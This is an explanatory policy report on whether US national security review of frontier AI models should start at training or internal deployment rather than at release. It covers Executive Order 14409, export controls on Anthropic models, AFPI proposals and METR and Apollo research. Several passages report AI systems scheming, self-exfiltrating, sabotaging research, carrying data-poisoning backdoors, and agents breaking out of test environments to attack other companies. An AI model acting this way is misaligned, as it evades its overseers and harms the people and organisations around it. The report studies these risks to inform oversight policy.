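# Should the creation of a new frontier AI model, and not only its release, trigger US national security review?

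## How the US government reviews frontier models, and when review begins

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few American companies lead in building them, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During 2026 the federal government made testing these models before release a matter of national security, mainly because the newest ones had become very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The timing of that review depends on when a developer plans to give outsiders access. In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump's administration, argued that this is too late, because a model matters to national security as soon as it has been trained, even if only the developer's staff can use it. Some others want review to stay tied to release, while others want the government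 to keep out of model development altogether.

### The stages of a model's life

Before training a model, the developer decides how large it will be, gathers data and reserves the specialized chips needed for training, often many months ahead. A government could learn of the plan at this stage, or require its approval, but there would be no model to test yet. Any judgment about danger would be a forecast based on the size of the project and the record of earlier models.

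Training takes weeks or months. The chips adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts text, code and images well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so testers could in principle examine a model before it is finished.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on chosen examples and on tasks with checkable answers, and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The model's abilities can grow a good deal at this stage. Because the refusals are added later, a version without them usually exists inside the company. The developer also runs its own tests. "Development" covers all the planning, training, fine-tuning and testing done before any outsider uses the model.

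The developer's own staff and systems then use the model to write code or run experiments, often before the public has heard of it. This use, called internal deployment, can last for months, and the company may decide never to release the model. While the model is known and available only inside the company, it is an undisclosed model.

Release means making a model available outside the company, and it commonly happens in two steps. Selected partners get the model first, perhaps security firms that can use it to find and repair flaws. The public gets access later, usually through an online service that the developer can restrict or switch off. Some developers instead publish the weights, which nobody can recall.

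In practice, the stages overlap. Companies continue to fine-tune models after release, and they may sell several products built on the same underlying model, some with more safeguards than others. A rule that applies to "a new model" therefore has to specify which of these versions count as new, and this problem came up almost at once in 2026.

### Notification, access and approval

A government can act at any of these stages with more or less force. The mildest form is notification, in which the developer tells officials that a model exists or is coming. Access lets government testers run the model and measure what it can do. Approval lets officials block the model, either before training starts or just before release.

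*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London, distinguishes access that developers grant voluntarily from access that the law requires. The American arrangement of June 2026 relies on voluntary access and a classified threshold. The European Union's AI Office can require access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, under powers set out publicly in the EU's AI Act.

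The timing of review is also separate from its strictness. Congress could require only notification before a training run, or full approval just before a public launch. Release-point review begins when a developer plans to give outsiders access. Upstream review begins earlier, at any stage from the plan to the finished but unreleased model. Both need a trigger, which is an event or measurement that makes a model subject to review.

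### Mythos and the testing agreements

In August 2024, during the Biden administration, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now does this testing.

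In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, its most powerful model to date, and held it back from the public. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and let only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government try it, under the name Project Glasswing. Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. (HSF Kramer calls the April model Mythos 5. Anthropic's own statement about its abilities refers to Mythos Preview.)

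In the statement, which California Insider quoted, Anthropic said Mythos's hacking skills had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool. A developer in that position cannot predict the danger from its training plan, so it has to test the trained model. Anthropic itself then chose to limit access to partners.

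The government's first formal response was to expand testing. On 5 May, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, so five developers now took part. The agreements cover evaluation before and after public release, and developers may provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This helps testers because they learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it only refuses, and an adversary who stole the weights could remove the refusals. But the agreements give CAISI only access to the models, and they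 define the timing of evaluation relative to public release.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of it concerns the defense of computer networks, with provisions on federal systems, hiring and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a way of deciding which models matter and a framework for dealing with their developers.

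Under Section 3(a), the agencies are to maintain a classified benchmarking process that tests models' cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the agency that defends civilian networks. Section 3 does not mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST. Because the designation depends only on cyber capabilities, it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had unremarkable hacking skills.

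Section 3(b) sets out the voluntary framework, and its clauses apply at different stages. Under the first, developers may ask the government to determine whether "model(s) under development" meet the designation. A company could ask about a partly trained model, or one that its staff already use, and get an answer long before any release. However, the developer has to ask first, and the clause sets no deadline for doing so.

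Under the second clause, developers would give the government access to covered models for "up to 30 days" before the date on which they intend to give those models to "other trusted partners." Thirty days is the maximum, so a two-day review would satisfy the clause. The period is counted back from partner access, which comes before public release. HSF Kramer's summary, like much commentary, refers to review before public release and so places the window later than the text does. If the framework had been in force in the spring, the window for Mythos would have closed in April, before the Glasswing partners received the model.

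The largest consequence is that the 30-day period never begins for a model its developer doesn't plan to release, because there is no release date from which to count. A company could join the framework, comply with every term, and still use a model well above the threshold internally for a year without starting the period. The first clause would let the company volunteer the model for a determination, but the order sets no period of access for a model used only within the company.

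Government officials see the model first, and under the third clause they and the developers also choose together which trusted partners get early access.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Because the list includes development, the disclaimer covers approval to develop a model as well as approval to release one. It does not mention a duty to notify, and a rule that companies must report a training run is not obviously a license or a permit, but the order creates no such rule. The disclaimer also applies only to what section 3 authorizes. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of those powers ten days later.

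The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss some models' risks if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the time allowed is too short. It also noted that the order depends on existing appropriations and leaves open which organizations would have the resources for the technical work.

On 5 June, the president issued a second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directing defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include information sharing and joint testing. Such work could bring officials into contact with models well before release, but it would be cooperation on security and would not include a review.

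### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable was essentially Mythos with safety guardrails for public use, so the same underlying model now existed in restricted and public forms. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview before the launch and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The law firm says the preview came after the order was signed, which would have given the government at most a week before the launch.

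Reports soon emerged that users could bypass Fable's guardrails and use it for cyberattacks. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive under export controls, the rules that restrict what American firms may supply to foreigners. It required the company to suspend "all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national," as quoted by RUSI, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell American users from foreign ones, so it shut off both models for all customers.

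On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic negotiated throughout and did not go to court. HSF Kramer describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The legal basis for the controls remains in dispute.

Officials had seen Fable before its launch and still acted three days afterward, so evidently the preview had not settled their concerns, or they had not found the flaw that later worried them. The directive also covered foreign employees, so it restricted internal deployment, which the executive order's 30-day access period does not. Officials imposed this restriction as an emergency measure, after the model was already public.

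### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI involved the government earlier with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company opened it to a small group of partners and said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. The government had requested the limited preview, and OpenAI had told it about the partners' participation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had intended an open launch that day. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from a left-leaning think tank. The same account notes that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

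For those twelve days the government exercised something very like approval. It held the model between partner access and public release, which is later than the window in section 3 of the order. No published rule required OpenAI to wait. HSF Kramer and the Center for American Progress both conclude that the controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier made refusal look risky. That is a reasonable inference from the sequence of events, but OpenAI's own explanation mentioned only the request.

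### The August framework

The White House finished the framework on time. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was complete, but the administration would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went to the White House to go over it. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the models it covers, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained secret.

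Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Semafor reported ahead of the meeting that several of the largest companies had not yet seen the details. A month later Axios, in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), reported that industry had received a draft and returned edits, but that nobody at the August meeting could scan or photograph the final text. Both accounts may be true if the draft and the final version differed. Because attendees could not copy the final text, the companies that follow the framework are working partly from memory.

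Public information about the framework for carrying out the executive order comes from anonymous sources. Several people with knowledge of the meetings told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, with no clear definition of "state-of-the-art." Three people also told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026) that the policy exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. The executive order contains no such exemption. It defines covered models by cyber capability alone, so a very capable open model could meet the order's definition but fall outside the framework.

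The leaks reveal little about when review begins. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, and Axios described it as how the administration reviews advanced models before release. Neither description suggests that officials moved the start of review earlier. Several senators sent a letter of inquiry about the secrecy, but the White House kept the framework secret. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still could not tell, beginning with which models it covers.

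### The accord and the Clayton task force

By then the administration had opened a second track. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such controls can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. But they are commitments about how a company governs itself, so the company can honor them without any official testing the model.

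On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job is to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). That private body might then write some of the rules on when a model needs outside scrutiny.

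The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock that runs out in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." The second area goes beyond the cyber threshold in the June order. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Incident reporting is a kind of notification triggered by something a model has done, regardless of plans for its release. If the duty covered internally deployed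 models, the government would for the first time have a regular way to learn about problems with a model that no outsider had used.

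## The case that a newly trained model is already a national security event

Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), wrote in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "these product releases are now national security events." He was writing in May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and kept it from the public. He cited the newest models' skill at finding software flaws and the companies' decision to stop offering the public their best models. But several of his reasons for alarm apply before any release. He argued that nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will arrive, that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated foreign state from stealing its models, and that a thief could easily train away the safeguards.

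In July, the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* extended the May phrase to "new developed models, and therefore new capabilities," and concluded that AI's national security implications "start when they are trained, not when they are released to the public."

### The July argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model matters to national security because of what it can do, at present mainly in hacking and perhaps later in biological weapons work.
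2. It can do these things once it has been trained, and the developer's staff then use it for weeks or months before anyone outside hears of it.
3. In that time a foreign government could steal the model or an employee could misuse it, while federal agencies have no chance to use it to prepare their defenses.
4. The June 2026 rules apply to models that a developer plans to release and to models that officials have named, so they miss a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

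AFPI concludes that the government needs to see the best models inside the companies, and "probably" needs access to them. The paper doesn't ask for any power to block a model, even though calling something a national security event sounds like a case for government control.

The delay in the second step has ordinary causes. Engineers need time to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, to make it cheaper to run and to improve it on important tasks. AFPI gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. This is a poor example of an undisclosed model, since everyone knew about o3 once OpenAI had announced it. The hidden period came before the announcement, and outsiders can rarely measure it. (AFPI puts the lead of internal models over public ones at about two months in early 2026.)

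AFPI also argues that companies use these models for AI research. It cites Anthropic's report that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80% of it. The figures show heavy internal use of AI but don't separate the work of undisclosed models from that of models already on sale.

AFPI derives four problems from these premises: the government cannot see the models, foreign adversaries can steal them, untrustworthy employees can use them, and controls written for old models do not cover new ones. The evidence is stronger for some of these problems than for others.

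### What the government can already see

No published rule requires a company to show the government a model when it first works. AFPI says that undisclosed models are "entirely unknown" to the government, which is too strong for the five developers with CAISI agreements. Those agreements provide for testing before public release, and OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before previewing it to partners. But in both cases, officials see a model because a launch is coming.

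AFPI's better example is Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company has never released a model, so a review system that begins with release gives officials no occasion to look at its work. AFPI has no evidence that the company has a dangerous model, but objects that the government would not know whether it had one.

The executive order is less of an obstacle than the word "loophole" suggests, because the Federal Register text includes a clause on "model(s) under development." AFPI acknowledges the clause but finds it unclear whether it involves any access or testing during development, and at what stage. The gap is therefore in how the order handles companies that would rather not come forward early, and in what officials may do with a model once they hear of it.

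### Theft

Much of AFPI's evidence on theft comes from earlier work. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony given to a House committee in April, described the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing more than two thousand pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The documents covered how Google runs its AI data centers, which would help someone build models, but stealing them is not the same as stealing a model. On the theft of model weights, Mahmood relied on the consultancy Gladstone AI, which reported in 2025 that company insiders believe foreign states regularly steal them. Insiders are well placed to judge, but their belief is much weaker evidence than a conviction.

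Distillation, the copying method that Mahmood documents best, doesn't work on undisclosed models. To distill a rival's model, a developer asks it a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic reported more than 16 million such exchanges with Chinese developers, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can distill only a model that accepts outside users, so keeping a model inside the company protects it from this method.

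Mahmood also uses distillation to explain why Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones. If Chinese developers were also regularly getting unreleased weights, the lag would probably be shorter. But the thieves may be keeping stolen weights for secret government use, in which case the theft would not affect public scores.

Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's incentives to steal American AI are "mixed." Beijing has banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips, but it still takes steps to acquire expertise, hardware and models.

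A spy might have good reason to prefer an unreleased model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a country that wants to lead rather than follow closely has to steal internal models, because models are already months old by the time they are released. It also reports that in July 2025 a government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. The leak shows that carelessness can expose internal models without any action by a foreign service.

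AFPI also argues that an adversary who steals an undisclosed model may have better hacking tools than anyone defending American networks outside the company that built it, whereas defenders already have access to a public model. This argument is the most distinctive part of AFPI's case on theft, and it supports giving defenders early access. Early access would reduce the damage from a theft but not prevent one, which would take better security at the company.

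### Employees

AFPI estimates that foreign nationals make up "over half" of the research staff at the top AI companies, and that unvetted Chinese nationals make up "perhaps as much as 50%" of that staff. The July paper gives no method for either estimate.

The nearest published basis is an April issue brief, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026). It cites an estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degrees in China "and are therefore likely Chinese nationals." The estimate comes from a 2022 talent survey by MacroPolo, a think tank's research project on China. In his House testimony the same day, Mahmood applied the 38% to American labs and research institutions together, which would include universities.

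Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that company-level figures are not public. It describes MacroPolo's 38% as the share of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences who studied in China as undergraduates, and dates the data to 2024. Whichever description is right, the survey recorded where people had studied. Some of them have since become American citizens, and many have never worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. The survey therefore provides no basis for raising the figure from 38% to 50%.

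The "over half" figure has somewhat better support. Just Security cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. But that group includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share of foreign nationals must be lower.

Better numbers still wouldn't show how many of these people pose a danger. Mahmood argues that China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and that Chinese agents pressure researchers abroad. Ding's conviction shows that the threat is real. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that many of the high-profile American cases against Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation. It cites a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified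 as Chinese said they had felt racially profiled by the US government. Nationality alone is a crude way to find the few people who would misuse a model, and it misses American employees altogether.

Two weeks after barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5, Commerce allowed selected partners, including their foreign employees, to use the model, AFPI reports. Just Security recommends vetting employees according to the damage they could do. Most staff would go through basic checks, people who query unreleased models would have their foreign contacts examined more closely, and the few who can move raw weights would face the strictest scrutiny. Companies would also log the prompts given to internal models and the responses. All of this could begin without government officials testing the model, so the insider problem is an argument for vetting at least as much as for government review.

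### Successor models

The last problem AFPI raises comes partly from how the June export controls were drafted, because they named two specific models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. AFPI gives the hypothetical example of a "Mythos 5.5" with better hacking skills, which foreign employees could have used freely while the law barred them from using the weaker Mythos 5. It adds that, according to some reports, a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls.

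If so, the gap mattered only briefly in that case, because Commerce lifted the controls on both named models by 30 June. Officials could have written the directive to cover any Anthropic model of equal or greater ability, but even then they would have depended on Anthropic to tell them that such a model existed.

### Three options and a trigger

AFPI offers the administration three ways to close the gap.

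The simplest option is to extend the voluntary framework. The agencies in charge would declare that the clause on models under development includes access to undisclosed models. AFPI argues that without this, a company could avoid review by altering a model slightly or by saying it didn't intend to release that version. The extension wouldn't require a new order, but a company could still decline. The agencies may have already done this in the August framework, and in October Conner still listed that framework's coverage as an open question.

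Such access may not be fully voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic made refusal look risky. If so, companies might comply with a request to see an internal model almost as readily as with a legal duty, but the request would have none of the limits that a law would set.

Under the second option, the president would require top companies to submit new covered models, and models likely to qualify if tested, to agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury. AFPI wants these agencies to use the models as well as measure them. It calls hacking ability at the level of Mythos 5 a "must-have" for the national security agencies and wants them to use it to harden networks before others get it.

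Under the third option, companies would report periodically, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models. The reports could cover test scores, the computing power devoted to internal use, and weaknesses in the models and the systems that hold them. The president could make this reporting voluntary or mandatory. This is the lightest option, and officials would learn things about a company's security that they could not learn by testing the model. But they would depend on the company's own measurements, and with monthly reports they might not learn of a model until staff had used it for several weeks.

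In the terms used earlier, the first two options are forms of access and the third is notification. None of them is approval.

All three options would use the same trigger. A company would have to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that performs at or above the company's best level on the classified hacking tests set up under the executive order. AFPI would add similar tests for biological weapons and other dangers once models become capable enough in those areas. Because the trigger compares a model with the company's other models, a developer far behind its rivals would still meet it with each new best model. The compulsory option is narrower because it also requires the model to be covered, or likely to be, under the government's threshold. All the options depend heavily on the classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*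 (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

AFPI's review would start when a capability appears. A half-trained model that matched the company's best would trigger it, so review could start earlier than the phrase "when they are trained" implies. A plan for a training run, however large, would not trigger it because there would be nothing to test.

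President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied earlier in one respect, because it required companies to report on planned training of the most powerful models. In December 2025, Mahmood and Burtell praised President Trump in *An America First Federal AI Framework* for revoking that "burdensome" order. Seven months later, after Mythos, AFPI proposed mandatory reports as one option. The two positions are compatible if the objection was to the rest of Biden's order, or to reporting based on the size of a training run, but the emphasis changed considerably.

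### The safety researchers' route

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had made a similar case about timing more than a year earlier, with different dangers in mind. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, criticized the practice of testing a model shortly before public release, an approach METR had itself worked within.

A powerful model can harm people who never use it while it is still inside the company, so a safety test just before release comes too late to prevent such harm. Someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR warned that the last of these could happen even during training. Testing before sale works for ordinary products, such as cars and toys, because they mainly endanger the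 people who buy them.

METR also noted that a company can take a model offline if customers misuse it, or stop internal use if employees do, but the weights will still exist and could be stolen. This is a better reason than any in AFPI's paper for treating the end of training as a turning point. It is also a reason to act sooner than AFPI proposes, since a company that finishes training before it has good security has already taken the risk. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast what a model would be able to do, secure their weights before building more powerful models, and avoid building models that their precautions could not handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before most of their staff started using a model.

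METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure" because it can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime, but said that such testing is insufficient on its own.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025 (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The report predicts that companies will keep more of their best systems for internal use, because a system that can do AI research is worth more as a private advantage than as a product. The leading company could then use its system to extend its lead.

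Apollo's report concentrates on two dangers. The first is loss of control through "scheming," Apollo's term for an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. If a company used such a system to build the next generation of models, the system could gather resources and influence its successors without anyone noticing. The second is that a company could make rapid progress that outsiders could not see, and gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions. The report sets aside most questions of misuse, so its argument overlaps very little with AFPI's argument about Chinese spies, and a reader could accept either one while rejecting the other.

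Both of Apollo's dangers were forecasts about future systems, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew little about companies' internal use of AI at the time. They thought it plausible that this use received minimal scrutiny, but said there was no public evidence either way. They also examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of these texts, and that some definitions expressly included internal use.

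The Hidden AI Frontier, published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, covers both worries about internal models, theft and untrustworthiness. A saboteur could tamper with a model or its training could go wrong, and a flawed model that helps train its successors could pass on its flaws. The commentary argues that companies may not fix this themselves because protection against the most capable states is very expensive, slows research, and partly benefits competitors. It cites a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND, whose top level is meant to withstand the world's most elite attackers. Google claimed alignment with level two in its published description of Gemini 2.5.

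AFPI also takes sabotage seriously. In his April brief, Mahmood cited research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in a model with 13 billion parameters, and he called such behaviors nearly impossible to detect. But a review triggered by high scores on hacking tests would probably miss a model sabotaged this way, because the model could score well and behave normally until it encountered its hidden cue. To find sabotage, reviewers would need some information about how the company trained the model, which AFPI's July options would not give them.

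### Different aims, different remedies

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) wants early review to help the United States win the AI race. In May, Mahmood told the government to reject "safetyism" and "doomerism," and listed faster adoption and lighter regulation alongside the security measures. AFPI's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from March 2026, argues for tracking where AI is heading partly so that the government can remove obstacles to it. It argues that if a small office had followed the growth of computing power, the government could have foreseen the industry's energy shortage and begun deregulating years earlier.

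METR argues that people have a right to know what risks a company is imposing on them, and it wants independent experts to examine the company's precautions. It also calls for stronger whistleblower protection and for companies to publish their policies for scaling up, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing risk. The reports AFPI proposes, by contrast, would go to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies, and none of its July options would inform the public. METR accepts that openness can conflict with security, and that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection against theft, a benefit AFPI doesn't discuss.

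Apollo addresses its recommendations to the companies. Stix and colleagues want developers to test for scheming before internal use begins, limit who may use the most advanced systems and for what, and set up two internal bodies to supervise them. Companies would also share information about a system's abilities and safeguards with selected government agencies, perhaps in return for energy supplies or help with security, and plan with governments for emergencies. Stix and colleagues say they focused on companies to keep the report's scope manageable, not to suggest that governments should stay out.

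The sharpest difference concerns power. If a company has better hacking tools than the government, AFPI's solution is to give the government the tools. Apollo worries that any small group could hold such capabilities without outside scrutiny. Stix and colleagues say many of their concerns would remain if the companies merged with a government project. AFPI's compulsory option could leave a few officials and executives sharing a secret kept from the rest of the country. That would satisfy AFPI's stated aims but only a small part of METR's or Apollo's.

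AI Frontiers comes closest to a program that could win support from both those who mainly fear theft and those who mainly fear scheming. It would require companies to tell the government about their most capable internal systems and their security plans, extend CAISI's voluntary evaluations to earlier stages, and perhaps require security clearances for key staff. It also says security firms could use a model in the months before release to find and repair flaws, while attackers still lack access to it. AFPI likewise praises early access for defenders. The two camps would still want officials to run different tests on a model.

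### AFPI's position after July

On 28 August the America First Policy Institute criticized a federal court for overturning the Department of War's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The institute objected to an important military supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. This fits the position in the July paper that advanced capabilities must be within the government's reach.

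AFPI moved closer to the safety researchers in a research report of 11 September. The report covered incidents between April and August in which experimental agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies. AFPI described the agents as acting autonomously, with no foreign thief or disloyal employee involved. METR had warned of this kind of danger, which does not fit any of the four problems AFPI identified in July.

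By then the argument in Washington had turned to whether AI development should slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax." In AFPI's 15 September statement, *America Must Win the AI Race and Protect National Security*, its chair of AI policy, Michael Faulkender, called for addressing "legitimate national-security risks through existing authorities."

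That wording suggests using powers that agencies already have rather than passing a new licensing law. It is compatible with extending the voluntary framework, but it would allow compulsory access only if an existing law lets the president demand it. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model*, AFPI has also promoted CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, as a model for AI oversight.

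## The case for reviewing models when they are about to be released

Most proposals for federal testing of frontier models would still start the review when a company is about to release a model. Supporters of these proposals include OpenAI, Anthropic, and policy analysts who took Mythos as a serious warning. The supporters disagree about whether officials should be able to block a launch and what the government should do about models that companies don't release.

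### Why release makes sense as a checkpoint

Release greatly increases the number of people who could misuse a model. Before release, the developer knows everyone who uses the model and can log what they do. Afterwards there may be millions of users, some under false names. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) noted that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos could run a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take people about 20 hours. They argued that widespread economic harm would be likely if "even a couple dozen bad actors" had such a model. A frontier company has far more than two dozen employees, so their argument also lends some support to AFPI's worries about insiders, although a company can vet its staff and has no comparable way to vet the public.

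METR considers testing before release insufficient, but says the approach would make sense if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. The hacking threat that prompted Washington to act in 2026 fits that condition reasonably well, but model theft and a model's sabotage of its own developer do not.

Waiting until a model is ready for release also lets testers examine the version the public will get, out of the many saved during development, with its refusals, filters and monitoring. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for evaluators to judge the safeguards and the risk of the system as a whole, which they can't do before the safeguards exist. In June, a way around Fable 5's guardrails alarmed Washington. According to Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), another company had found it and reported it to officials who had not taken part in the earlier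 evaluations. A test of the newly trained model would have revealed its hacking skills but not the weakness in its guardrails.

A launch date lets agencies reserve staff and computers, and lets software companies get ready to issue patches. The developer also has a strong reason to cooperate. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball explained that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay" is expensive. Ball was complaining about government delays, but the same pressure gives a company good reason to answer testers' questions quickly. A launch is also hard to hide, so officials would find out that day if a company skipped a legally required review, whereas a company could conceal an internal model for months.

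Finally, the government has few people who can do this work. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by early May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether CAISI could keep up even with releases, noting that developers had released six models in a recent three-month period. Reviewing internal versions too would add to the queue, and CAISI would review some versions that developers later abandon. AFPI's trigger would limit the extra work, but several versions from one training run could meet it.

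### Voluntary testing before a launch

Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, published their plan on 5 May, four weeks before the president signed Executive Order 14409. They proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI any model with "materially new capabilities" two or three weeks before general release, for what they called a "kick the tires" period.

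If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. If CISA's director then decided that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could draw on an existing federal fund to help states, cities and companies find and fix their weaknesses before the launch. Small organizations would gain the most, since many can't do this work themselves.

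Ball and Frazier expected companies to agree because a company that skipped testing, and whose model was then used in a wave of attacks, would face public anger and probably stricter rules. They imagined a developer releasing a strong hacking model days before the November elections, and losing candidates then blaming it for tampering with the results. Loesel (2026) endorsed the idea two days later in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Loesel saw it as a way to avoid compulsory government sign-off.

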